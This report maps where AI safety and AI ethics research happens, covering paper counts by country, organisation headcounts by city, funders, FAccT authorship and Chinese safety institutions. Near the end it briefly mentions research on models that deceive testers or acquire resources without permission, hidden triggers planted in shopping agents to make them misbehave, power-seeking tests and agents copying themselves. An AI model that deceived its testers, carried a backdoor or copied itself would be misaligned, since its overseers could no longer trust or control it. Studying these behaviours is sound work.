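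The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), comes closest to ranking countries by conference papers. It counts papers matching keywords related to "responsible AI" at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI, and the two ethics conferences. The term includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security, so this definition is closer to ETO's than to the narrow one. In 2024 the United States had 788 such papers and China had 322. In 2025 China had 812 and the United States had 394.

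Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. China already had that lead in 2024, however, so it doesn't explain the reversal well. Responsible AI papers rose by 19% overall in 2025, yet the American count fell by exactly half. The NeurIPS figures show no sign that American researchers cut back that much. It seems more likely that the compilers changed how they assigned papers to countries. If so, the 2025 figures probably overrepresent China and the 2024 figures underrepresent it, so neither year is a safe basis for a ratio.

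### How scarce Chinese safety papers are

Under ETO's definition, China has published 6,772 AI safety articles, the second most of any country and more than Germany and Britain combined. But these articles make up only a small share of China's very large output of AI research.

This relative shortage might not hold under a narrower definition of AI safety. Excluding fairness papers would raise China's ratio if its researchers write few of them. Excluding robustness work, such as studies of image classifiers that fail in fog, would lower the ratio if that work makes up a large share of Chinese safety research. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the German car-parts and appliance maker Robert Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A definition centred on severe harm from advanced AI would surely change the order of that list,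 and it could change the order of the countries too.

A third way to define the field is by who did the work, which makes Chinese papers look scarcest. Counting only papers with a known tie to a safety organisation or funder would exclude five out of six safety papers from the 2026 conferences. Chinese papers would be especially likely to be excluded, because few Chinese groups are on lists of such organisations and funders. The shortage would reflect who belongs to the safety network rather than what researchers in China study.

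## Where AI safety organisations, jobs and funders are

The AI safety network is small enough to count organisation by organisation. About three in five people at its larger organisations work for one based in the San Francisco Bay Area or Britain.

### A headcount by city

Nobody seems to have published a current count by city, so that estimate comes from sorting the organisations in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

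McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. The method favours groups that call themselves AI safety organisations. The list includes some university teams, but probably not professors who work on alignment part-time without advertising it. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley wrote that the centre had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge wrote that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people credited to that centre worked on governing the most advanced AI.

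The list has five Chinese entries with 45 staff, about 4% of the total. Ten of the 45 are listed under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that represents Chinese institutions abroad. But the association has no staff, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for the training programme MATS. The list also omits other Chinese groups, so 4% is a poor estimate of China's share and probably too low.

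The table is an original count and covers active entries with at least ten staff, which account for about three quarters of the total. McAleese gives no locations, so the table lists each organisation under its headquarters city. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, is on McAleese's list twice, so it is counted once, using the higher figure.

| Headquarters | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
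|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 223 | 41 |
| London | 119 | 100 |
| Cambridge, England | 15 | 25 |
| Brussels | 0 | 50 |
| Beijing | 10 | 22 |
| Washington | 0 | 30 |
| Boston area | 22 | 0 |
| Montreal | 10 | 0 |
| Other cities | 10 | 39 |
| No single base | 40 | 78 |

The Bay Area and Britain have almost the same number of staff, 264 and 259, but the Bay Area has far more technical staff and Britain far more of the rest. The technical gap is probably wider than the table shows. McAleese puts the technical safety staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at only 85 in total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a columnist's rough estimate that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A full flight would still carry several times 85 people, and two of the three companies are in San Francisco. The table also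 counts staff by headquarters, so DeepMind staff who live in California are counted in London. In 2026 Effective Altruism, the website of a movement described below, listed the same DeepMind safety job in London and in several American cities.

Washington's figure is certainly too low, because McAleese's list omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group founded by a former congressman. The group has 34 employees according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, and adding them would more than double Washington's total. London's total, on the other hand, includes 15 people at the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose work most people would call AI ethics.

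Oxford has no entry large enough for the table, although people in the field still call it a hub that people move to for safety work. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) moved its office to London in April 2025. The two Oxford groups still on the list have ten staff between them. Cambridge's count could also fall, because all 15 technical staff belong to the group of one professor, David Krueger, who has since taken a post in Montreal.

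### How the hubs arose

Oxford and the Bay Area had the first institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which started in 2000, settled in the Bay Area, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Two communities grew around them and supplied much of the early staff and money. Oxford philosophers started effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the greatest risks. The rationalists, who met through LessWrong and shared an interest in clear reasoning, gathered in Berkeley. Of the 1,163 people who answered effective altruism's 2020 survey, 100 lived in the Bay Area, about 80 in London and about 50 in Oxford.

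DeepMind started in London in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic later started in San Francisco. This gave anyone who wanted to study the most capable models, or to influence the companies training them, another reason to live nearby. Leaving also became harder as more organisations arrived. Around 2021 MIRI considered moving to Bellingham, a small city near the Canadian border, partly to save money. It stayed, reportedly because it did not want to lose the community around it.

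The British government strengthened London's position in April 2023 by setting up a taskforce on the most capable AI models, which later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, with persuading OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise access to their models before release. Few researchers outside the companies had similar access, so the institute could use it to attract researchers to London.

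Even so, the government announced in May 2024 that the institute would open a second office in San Francisco to recruit from Silicon Valley, BusinessCloud reported. The institute then had 30 staff and an initial £100 million. By 2025 McAleese put its staff at 75, including non-technical roles. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes Britain as gaining influence through its growing network of safety organisations. The headcount supports this for governance and model testing, but the largest group of technical researchers is still in California.

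London was also the natural choice for other reasons. More than 40% of British AI firms are there, according to *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (2026), a study of the country's AI industry. GovAI moved there from Oxford for similar reasons. It can hold events for officials and companies and lend desks to visitors in its new office at King's Cross, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### What each hub does

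The Bay Area specialises in technical research close to the AI companies. METR measures what new models can do, Redwood Research works on control, and the start-up Goodfire works on interpretability. MATS trains new researchers there. The main shared office is Constellation in downtown Berkeley, which occupies five floors and hosts 200 to 400 people a day, according to its 2026 job advert *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*. *Site Operations Lead*, another Constellation advert that is apparently older, lists four floors. San Francisco has a smaller shared office called Mox.

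London's organisations focus on testing and governance. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities, while GovAI studies how companies and governments should manage the risks. LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, provides shared desks and houses training programmes. Cambridge is more academic, and the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk are both at the university.

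Washington's organisations work on American policy, which is hard to do elsewhere because it depends on regular contact with officials. Georgetown's CSET is the largest of them on McAleese's list. GovAI ran its first fellowship in the city in October 2025 and planned a larger one for summer 2026.

### Jobs and funders

Job adverts also show where the field is, but the only count by city is old. A comment in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a LessWrong discussion from May 2024 or earlier, gives counts from a filtered search of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. Of 112 AI safety and policy jobs, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and 35 were remote or somewhere else. The board was adding about 105 AI jobs a month in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), so 112 is a small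 sample. The charity also warns that it knows the nonprofit world best and may miss jobs outside it.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers a much larger set of adverts from the same board, from the three years up to March 2026. It sorts many of them by type of employer, but not by city. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs, and most of the others were in the United States or Britain. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645 jobs at AI companies. Together, these two employers posted 13% of all the adverts.

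Training programmes publish their graduates' employers but not the cities they live in. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Constellation lists METR, Redwood, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the American and British institutes among its participants' later employers. Nearly all of these have their headquarters in the Bay Area or London, so the programmes probably reinforce the concentration there.

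The main funders are near the hubs. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is in San Francisco and supports groups in all the main hubs. In 2025 it funded GovAI, as did the Survival and Flourishing Fund and London-based Longview Philanthropy. GovAI's spending nearly doubled that year to $11.9 million, so much of London's growth in governance research may depend on a few philanthropic funders.

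Britain has begun to fund research abroad as well. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes an international grant programme led by the AI Security Institute, with support from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the institute's Canadian counterpart. Unusually, researchers can apply for money and computing power without moving to London.

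### Smaller centres

Much of Montreal's role is due to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks backed by 33 governments. The report's secretariat in January 2025 had eight people from the British institute and two from Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. Bengio also started LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, in 2025. It had about ten staff that year by McAleese's estimate, and Effective Altruism published a job advert for it in 2026. Toronto often appears on informal lists of secondary hubs, but none of McAleese's larger groups has its headquarters there.

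Paris has two groups on McAleese's list, SaferAI with 14 staff and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) with five. The city also hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Berlin has none of the larger groups, but Germany set up a national safety institute at some point after 2024, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* by CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Singapore has so far mostly brought researchers together. At a conference there in 2025, scientists from several parts of the world agreed on the research priorities in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The city also has a shared office, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, whose founder came from abroad and worked with a local partner.

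Canada, France and Singapore were founding members of a network of government safety institutes in 2024. A country's membership is weak evidence that one of its cities is a hub, because Kenya was also a founding member, yet McAleese's list has no Kenyan organisation. Local groups across Africa are few and small.

### Whether the field should spread out

Constellation argues in a job advert, *Expression of Interest*, that people who work in the same building all year can build trust and share ideas in a way that an occasional conference doesn't allow. Newcomers also meet the people who might hire them. But Constellation chooses its participants carefully, and many of them might have found jobs at METR or Anthropic anyway. Research on ordinary companies also leaves the benefits of concentration uncertain. *Code, Capital, and Clusters* found London's AI firms to be the most productive in Britain,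 but it also linked productivity to a firm's size and technical specialisation, so London's advantage could come partly from the size and specialisation of its firms.

Supporters of new hubs worry about groupthink. They note that the British and Californian communities already have different priorities, and argue that this disagreement improves the work of both. This supports having at least two hubs, but it is less clear that a third or a tenth would add as much. One proposal would send experienced founders to cities such as Seoul, Jakarta or Cairo for three to six months, each with a standard playbook and existing course material. Hubs that start this way might well adopt the course designers' outlook.

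A better argument is that a mid-career engineer with a house and children can't move to Berkeley as easily as a graduate can, and visas keep others out altogether. The field needs experienced people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was holding organisations back, because juniors had too few people to supervise them. The study didn't test whether relocation caused the shortage, and some senior people may prefer better-paid work or have no interest in AI safety.

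Opponents of new hubs reply that anyone capable of starting one could probably do something more valuable, and that a hub's best members might leave for London or San Francisco as soon as they get an offer. They also argue that a shared office is pointless until there are people to use it, but the founder of a hub in Lisbon reports that many interested people turned up once they had somewhere to go. Other critics accept the need for more hubs but would rather support local organisers than send founders from abroad, because organisers need to know the city.

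The Lisbon example shows that people can be interested in AI safety where there is no hub, but they also need employers. A shared office in Seattle would give an experienced engineer colleagues and perhaps somewhere to do a remote job. It would help her much less if most safety organisations still expected staff to live in San Francisco or London.

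## Where AI ethics researchers and organisations are

Most AI ethics researchers work at universities, so they are spread across many more cities than AI safety researchers. Nearly all of those universities are in North America and Europe, and Chinese institutions barely appear at the field's leading conference, FAccT.

### Who writes for FAccT

FAccT accepted 325 of 985 submissions for its 2026 meeting in Montréal, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). The organisers break these papers down by subject but not by country. ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024 gives every author's institution and country. The 2024 column below is an original count of the first authors of the first 75 papers on that list, which has about 175 papers, judging by the acceptance rate in ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025). The 2022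 column comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023).

| Region | First authors, 2024 | All authors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 43 (57%) | 461 (63%) |
| Europe and Central Asia | 29 (39%) | 223 (31%) |
| East Asia and Pacific | 1 (1%) | 31 (4%) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| South Asia | 0 | 4 (0.5%) |
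| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0 | 0 |

Stanford HAI published only percentages by region, but they fit a total of 729 exactly. It says it counted accepted submissions, which can't be right because FAccT accepted fewer than half that many papers even in 2026, so it almost certainly counted authors.

In the 2024 FAccT sample, the United States had 40 first authors, Britain 10, Germany 8, the Netherlands 4 and Canada 3. France and Switzerland had two each, and six other countries had one each. Britain and Germany each had about 4% of first authors at NeurIPS 2025, so their representation ratios at FAccT are both around 3. The American ratio is about 1.7. The sample is small, and FAccT also attracts lawyers and philosophers who would not submit to NeurIPS. Still, Britain is far better represented here than in ETO's count of safety articles, where it had only its proportional share.

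None of the 75 papers had an author at a Chinese institution, even as a co-author. There could be a few among the other hundred. But if five of the 175 papers had Chinese first authors and the list is in random order, the chance of finding none in the first 75 would be only 6%. The 2022 figures point the same way. East Asia and the Pacific includes Australia, Japan and South Korea, but even if all 31 authors from the region had worked in China, its ratio to its 28% of NeurIPS authors that year would be

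$$R = \frac{4.25}{28} \approx 0.15$$

The figures for Latin America and Africa look just as bad, but for a different reason. Together the two regions had only 11 of the 5,763 first authors at NeurIPS 2025. At the same rate, FAccT's 729 authors in 2022 would have included one or two people from these regions, but Latin America alone had five. Most of the loss in these regions therefore seems to happen at the first stage, before anyone chooses between ethics and another topic.

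First-author counting also hides some Latin American work. One of the 2024 papers is about detecting gender bias in Brazilian court decisions. Three of its four authors worked in Brazil, but the first was at the University of Tübingen, so the table counts it as European. Counting every paper with at least one author in Latin America raises the region's total from one to four. Authors' affiliations also don't always match the region a paper is about. A study of Amharic searches on YouTube counts as American because both authors were at Berkeley.

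AIES is harder to map. Stanford HAI's newer figures by country merge it with FAccT and four general conferences.

Broader collections of ethics papers contain slightly more Asian work. A team led by Abdullah Hasan Safir, a doctoral student at Cambridge, analysed nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024. Of the top 50 institutions, 44 were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia, according to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025). A top-50 list exaggerates such gaps, because a country can have many ethics researchers without any one university making the list. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) counted all first authors instead, and most of them still came from the Global North throughout the period it covered. The review classed all of Asia, including China, as part of the Global South.

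China had 4–5% of the AI ethics papers in *Towards a Privacy and Security-Aware Framework for Ethical AI* (2024), about the same as Britain. Germany and Australia had 10% each. The percentages imply a sample of only about 106 papers, so a few more papers from any country would change its rank. Taken at face value, China's share of these papers is about a fifth of its share of AI articles.

### Universities, institutes and campaign groups

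The 75 first authors came from about 60 institutions. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh had four, while the University of Michigan, the University of Amsterdam and the Alan Turing Institute in London had three each.

Many of the American researchers work in computer science departments, but schools of information, which combine computing with social science, are also important employers. Hindi (2025), in *ACM FAccT 2025*, lists papers from Michigan's school on topics such as the regulation of AI that tries to detect emotions. The University of Texas at Austin's school recruited David Gray Widder, who studies power and responsibility in AI supply chains, in December 2025 (UT Austin iSchool, 2026).

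In Europe, two of Amsterdam's three first authors were at its Institute for Information Law. Several doctoral students from the Oxford Internet Institute presented at FAccT in 2025 (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025), and one of the 2024 first authors was at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre. First authors in Germany were more scattered, working in Tübingen, Munich, Berlin, Bochum, Düsseldorf and elsewhere.

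Research and campaign groups contribute fewer papers and spend more time on policy. Data & Society and the AI Now Institute are in New York, and the Center for Democracy & Technology is in Washington. Staff from all three ran a session at ACM FAccT on how researchers could influence policy in the United States and the European Union. One of them had worked at the White House and another had advised the Federal Trade Commission. In Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute is in London, AlgorithmWatch is in Berlin, and European Digital Rights, an alliance of campaign groups, is in Brussels.

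These groups rely heavily on large charitable foundations, most of which do not fund AI safety. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations helped fund the launch of the Distributed AI Research Institute.

American money also influences ethics researchers elsewhere. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners in ten countries, including Brazil, Ghana and India. Many disliked the term "Global South" because it groups together very different places, but felt pressure to use it because the United States remains the centre of research and funding. All the interviewees spoke English and already worked on global politics, so the study is better evidence that this pressure exists than of how common it is.

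### Work created by European law

Ethics researchers have plenty of European regulation to study, including the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), its law on online platforms (the Digital Services Act) and its general law on AI (the AI Act). In a 2024 FAccT paper, computer scientists and legal scholars at Maastricht and Utrecht analysed a public database that the Digital Services Act created for platforms' decisions about users' content. Another FAccT paper that year investigated whether the public wanted bans on using AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits.

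Companies need advice on the same laws. In a 2025 McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 60% of organisations said the GDPR influenced their decisions about responsible AI, 43% named the AI Act, and only 21% named a US presidential order on AI. The survey doesn't show where the resulting jobs are, since a Chicago company that sells to Europeans can hire its lawyers in Chicago.

The European share of FAccT authors rose from 19% in 2021 to 31% in 2022. Stanford HAI links this to the growing involvement of European governments and universities in AI policy. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the conference also more than doubled in size in 2022, so a single jump is weak evidence.

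Laws can also attract interest from researchers abroad. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Data & Society in New York won a best paper award in 2024 for a joint study of New York City's rules on auditing algorithms for bias.

### Where ethics guidelines come from

Organisations that publish principles for AI are concentrated in many of the same countries. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents, about two thirds of them from North America and Western Europe. Reviews like these easily miss documents in languages the reviewers don't read.

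China has fewer AI ethics guidelines than the EU or the United States, according to an AlgorithmWatch inventory cited by Stanford HAI. Chinese scholars draw considerably on European ones. Researchers at the University of Turku in Finland examined 328 papers on AI ethics in China, published between 2011 and 2020, from the Chinese-language repository CNKI. They found 43 references to the GDPR and 40 to the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, compared with 21 to China's own governance principles.

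### The people whom ethics papers study

The best-known geographic statistic about FAccT describes the people whose data the papers used. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined how far the conference relied on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reviewed 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and could analyse 128. Most of the others had no human participants or didn't make the participants' country clear. Of the 128 papers, 84% used only Western participants and 63% used only Americans.

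These percentages measure where the papers' data came from, not where the researchers worked. Ninety of the 128 papers relied entirely on ready-made datasets, most often income data from the American census and records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A researcher in Shanghai who tested an algorithm on the COMPAS records would have added to the American total. Germany came second with 20 papers, but 13 of those used the same set of German credit records.

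Septiandri and colleagues separately recorded the affiliations of the 128 papers' authors, who worked in 20 countries, 13 of them Western. Three quarters of the papers had authors in only one country.

The same method gives 76% for CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, so FAccT's reliance on Western participants was somewhat greater but not exceptional. A later study found only 37% at ICWSM, a conference on social media research (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia 2024, in *WEIRD ICWSM*). Much of that difference could come from how the two studies treated papers that didn't make the participants' country clear. The FAccT study excluded them, while the ICWSM study assumed that their datasets had users wherever the platform was popular, so those using a worldwide platform would hardly ever count as exclusively Western. The ICWSM team acknowledges that its results look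 more Western without this assumption.

The ICWSM study reviewed 416 FAccT papers from the conference's first five years, 2018–2022. Its figures for FAccT are now out of date, since the conference accepted 543 papers in 2025 and 2026 alone.

### Host cities, visas and remote attendance

FAccT met in Seoul in 2022, Chicago in 2023, Rio de Janeiro in 2024 and Athens in 2025. Changing location seems to have had little effect on who writes the papers. East Asia and the Pacific had only 4% of authors in 2022, the year of the Seoul meeting, and just one of the 75 first authors sampled for Rio worked in Brazil. A nearby venue might still bring in students and campaigners who aren't presenting, but they wouldn't appear in a list of papers.

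Visa problems can prevent authors from attending ACM FAccT even after it has accepted their papers. For 2026 the organisers moved final decisions forward to 15 April, about ten weeks before the Montréal meeting, to give authors more time to apply for visas. This left less time for reviewing, and the organisers admit that some reviews lacked detail.

The conference also automatically offers a lower registration fee to people from countries that its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), classes as economically developing, according to ACM FAccT's *Important Dates*. In 2025 it also had a financial support scheme. A lower fee alone won't help people much if they can't afford the flight to Montréal.

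The organisers planned to livestream and record the conference's more than 250 sessions for people who couldn't travel to Athens, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). Remote viewers need no visa or flight, but they have fewer chances to meet a future co-author or employer.

### How ethics differs from safety

At most about a quarter of the first authors in the 2024 sample worked in Britain or the Bay Area, even assuming that everyone at an American company laboratory was in California. About three in five staff at the larger safety organisations work in those two places. An AI ethics researcher can spend a full career at a university in Pittsburgh or Amsterdam, where a safety researcher would have few specialist employers.

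The two fields meet in places where both are established. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI contributed to a 2024 FAccT paper on making AI agents easier to monitor, with co-authors in Britain, the United States and Canada. ACM FAccT (2026) advertised an evening event during the 2026 conference for attendees and Montréal's AI safety community.

China is nearly absent from FAccT and from the main lists of safety organisations, but its researchers publish on related subjects. Stanford HAI's count of Chinese responsible AI papers in 2025 has problems, but it is more than three times the 218 papers FAccT accepted from all countries that year, so most of the Chinese papers must have appeared elsewhere. Many may be about security or explainability rather than fairness.

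Stanford HAI describes the Chinese-language AI ethics literature as having little overlap with Western research communities. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), a study of papers from FAccT and AIES, says its subject is AI ethics "as conceptualized by Western societies". Counts based on those conferences will therefore miss much of the Chinese work. As in AI safety, China lags much further behind in its organised community than in published research on the topics.

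## AI safety and ethics research inside China

Most Chinese safety researchers work at universities or state-backed laboratories that also do much other research. Directories of the safety network mainly list organisations that specialise in safety, so they omit many of these researchers and make China's safety community look smaller than it is.

### University groups and state laboratories

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, identified eleven main research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher listed among the last two or three authors on three or more papers about the safety of advanced models. Authors in those positions usually guided the work. Most of the groups were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities each had at least two.

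Two of the other groups are hard to assign to one country. Microsoft Research Asia works in China but has an American owner. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is Chinese, but its safety researchers were in the United States.

University groups answer to their universities, whose presidents are generally Communist Party officials. This keeps research priorities in line with national goals, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment based on dozens of interviews. This oversight doesn't seem to stop professors from raising alarming possibilities. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only Turing Award winner, told the state-backed World AI Conference in 2024 that advanced AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing.

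Shanghai AI Laboratory does more safety research than any other state-backed institute. It has a dedicated safety programme and produced about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database, according to *China's AI Safety Money Problem* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It also trains the InternLM family of language models. The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trains models too, but safety research there competes with a much wider range of work.

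The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is more specialised. Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues describe Beijing-AISI as the city's equivalent of a national AI safety institute and say that it appears to test Chinese models. Zeng is also the last author on *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the most advanced models.

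### State testers and standards committees

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published the first results of its safety benchmark in April 2024. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register for another round of tests, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

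CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI test models for very different things, from producing text that officials think damages China's image to helping someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear.

Standards come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. ChinaTalk calls the committee's working group on AI safety arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, his deputies come from CAICT, from the national computer emergency response team, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from a state centre that evaluates information security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating risks from the most advanced models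 and for countries to recognise one another's test results.

TC260's safety framework covers models that deceive their testers or acquire resources without permission, but it does not impose mandatory duties on developers based on how capable their models are. That may change for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for them, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

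### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

CnAISDA is a coalition of people who already have jobs at its member institutions, whereas the British institute employs its own researchers and tests models. In its first months, CnAISDA showed few signs of doing any testing. Singer and colleagues found that its main purpose was to represent China abroad, although it also advises the government. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and describes the body as a research network.

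Forming a coalition of the main candidates also let the government avoid choosing between them. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had seemed to be bidding to become the national institute, and websites had appeared for self-described national institutes. One coalition member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it provides administrative support or represents industry.

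It is unclear whom CnAISDA answers to. Its leaders credibly claim to have government support, but *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office. Some of its members are under ministries, and the state supervises all of them. Its contact address is at Tsinghua, and its first website was only in English.

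CnAISDA appears to have little power over companies. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Chinese developers renewed under its name the voluntary safety commitments they had first made through CAICT. DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not take part in the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

### Concordia AI and the companies

Concordia AI is the closest Chinese equivalent to the specialist nonprofits of Berkeley and London. Its researcher Kwan Yee Ng calls it a social enterprise in her talk *AI Policy in China*. Concordia publishes surveys of the field, tests models for dangerous abilities and runs a safety forum at the World AI Conference. It has also worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework for managing severe risks, and has a base in Singapore. Ng helped write the first International AI Safety Report and contributed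 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Concordia AI also publishes unflattering figures about Chinese companies. It found that only five of the ten leading AI firms reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted individual models and found a much lower rate of reporting. Of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result, and only nine had one at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

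The two counts are compatible, because a company needs to publish only one result to be among Concordia AI's five. The 857 models also go back to 2021, when few companies anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and neither count includes unpublished tests.

Chinese companies also publish little safety research, and much less than American companies, according to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). ByteDance may narrow the gap. Its AI research unit, Seed, formed an alignment and preparedness team in 2026 and advertised ten research posts, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. State-backed media called the team the first safety and alignment division at a leading Chinese AI developer. But Concordia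 AI's list already included ByteDance's Responsible AI team in 2024, so the new team's place inside Seed may matter more than its being first.

### The growth of safety research

In the six months to spring 2024, Chinese researchers released nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced models, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a new edition of the survey, published on 14 July 2026. By the middle of that year, Concordia AI was recording 50–60 papers a month in its database, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast host's account of a visit.

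Monthly output therefore rose to three to four times its early 2024 level in a little over two years. Cognitive Revolution describes a more than tenfold increase from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023. Measured from Concordia AI's own figure of 6 a month, the increase is eight- to tenfold.

Safety's share of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026, and the conferences also accepted more papers. Much of the growth in Chinese safety research may only reflect the growth of the field as a whole.

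Concordia AI's count is also much narrower than ETO's. Its 15 papers a month would be 180 a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 2,100 Chinese safety articles that ETO's figures imply for 2024. Concordia AI included only work on large general models and on models for scientific research, such as those biologists use, which excluded many safety papers about smaller systems. ETO also counts work on fairness.

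For its survey, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", which is a loose criterion for treating a paper as Chinese. It included ByteDance's safety papers from the United States, which would count as American if papers were sorted by affiliation country. The survey also covers researchers at the University of Hong Kong, so its totals are not directly comparable with conference data that exclude Hong Kong.

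Alignment was the most common topic in the 2024 survey. Several groups were working on "unlearning", or making a trained model forget something, such as dangerous knowledge. Robustness was another strong area. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat planted hidden triggers in AI agents that shop online and found that the triggers could often make the agents misbehave. A group at Tianjin University built tests for whether models seek power or show signs of self-awareness.

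Interpretability research on advanced models was rare, although interpretability is the largest safety subject at the three main conferences. Part of this difference comes from counting only work on advanced models, because interpretability researchers often study smaller ones. Concordia AI's AI Safety in China newsletters cover later papers on interpretability and on whether AI agents can copy themselves.

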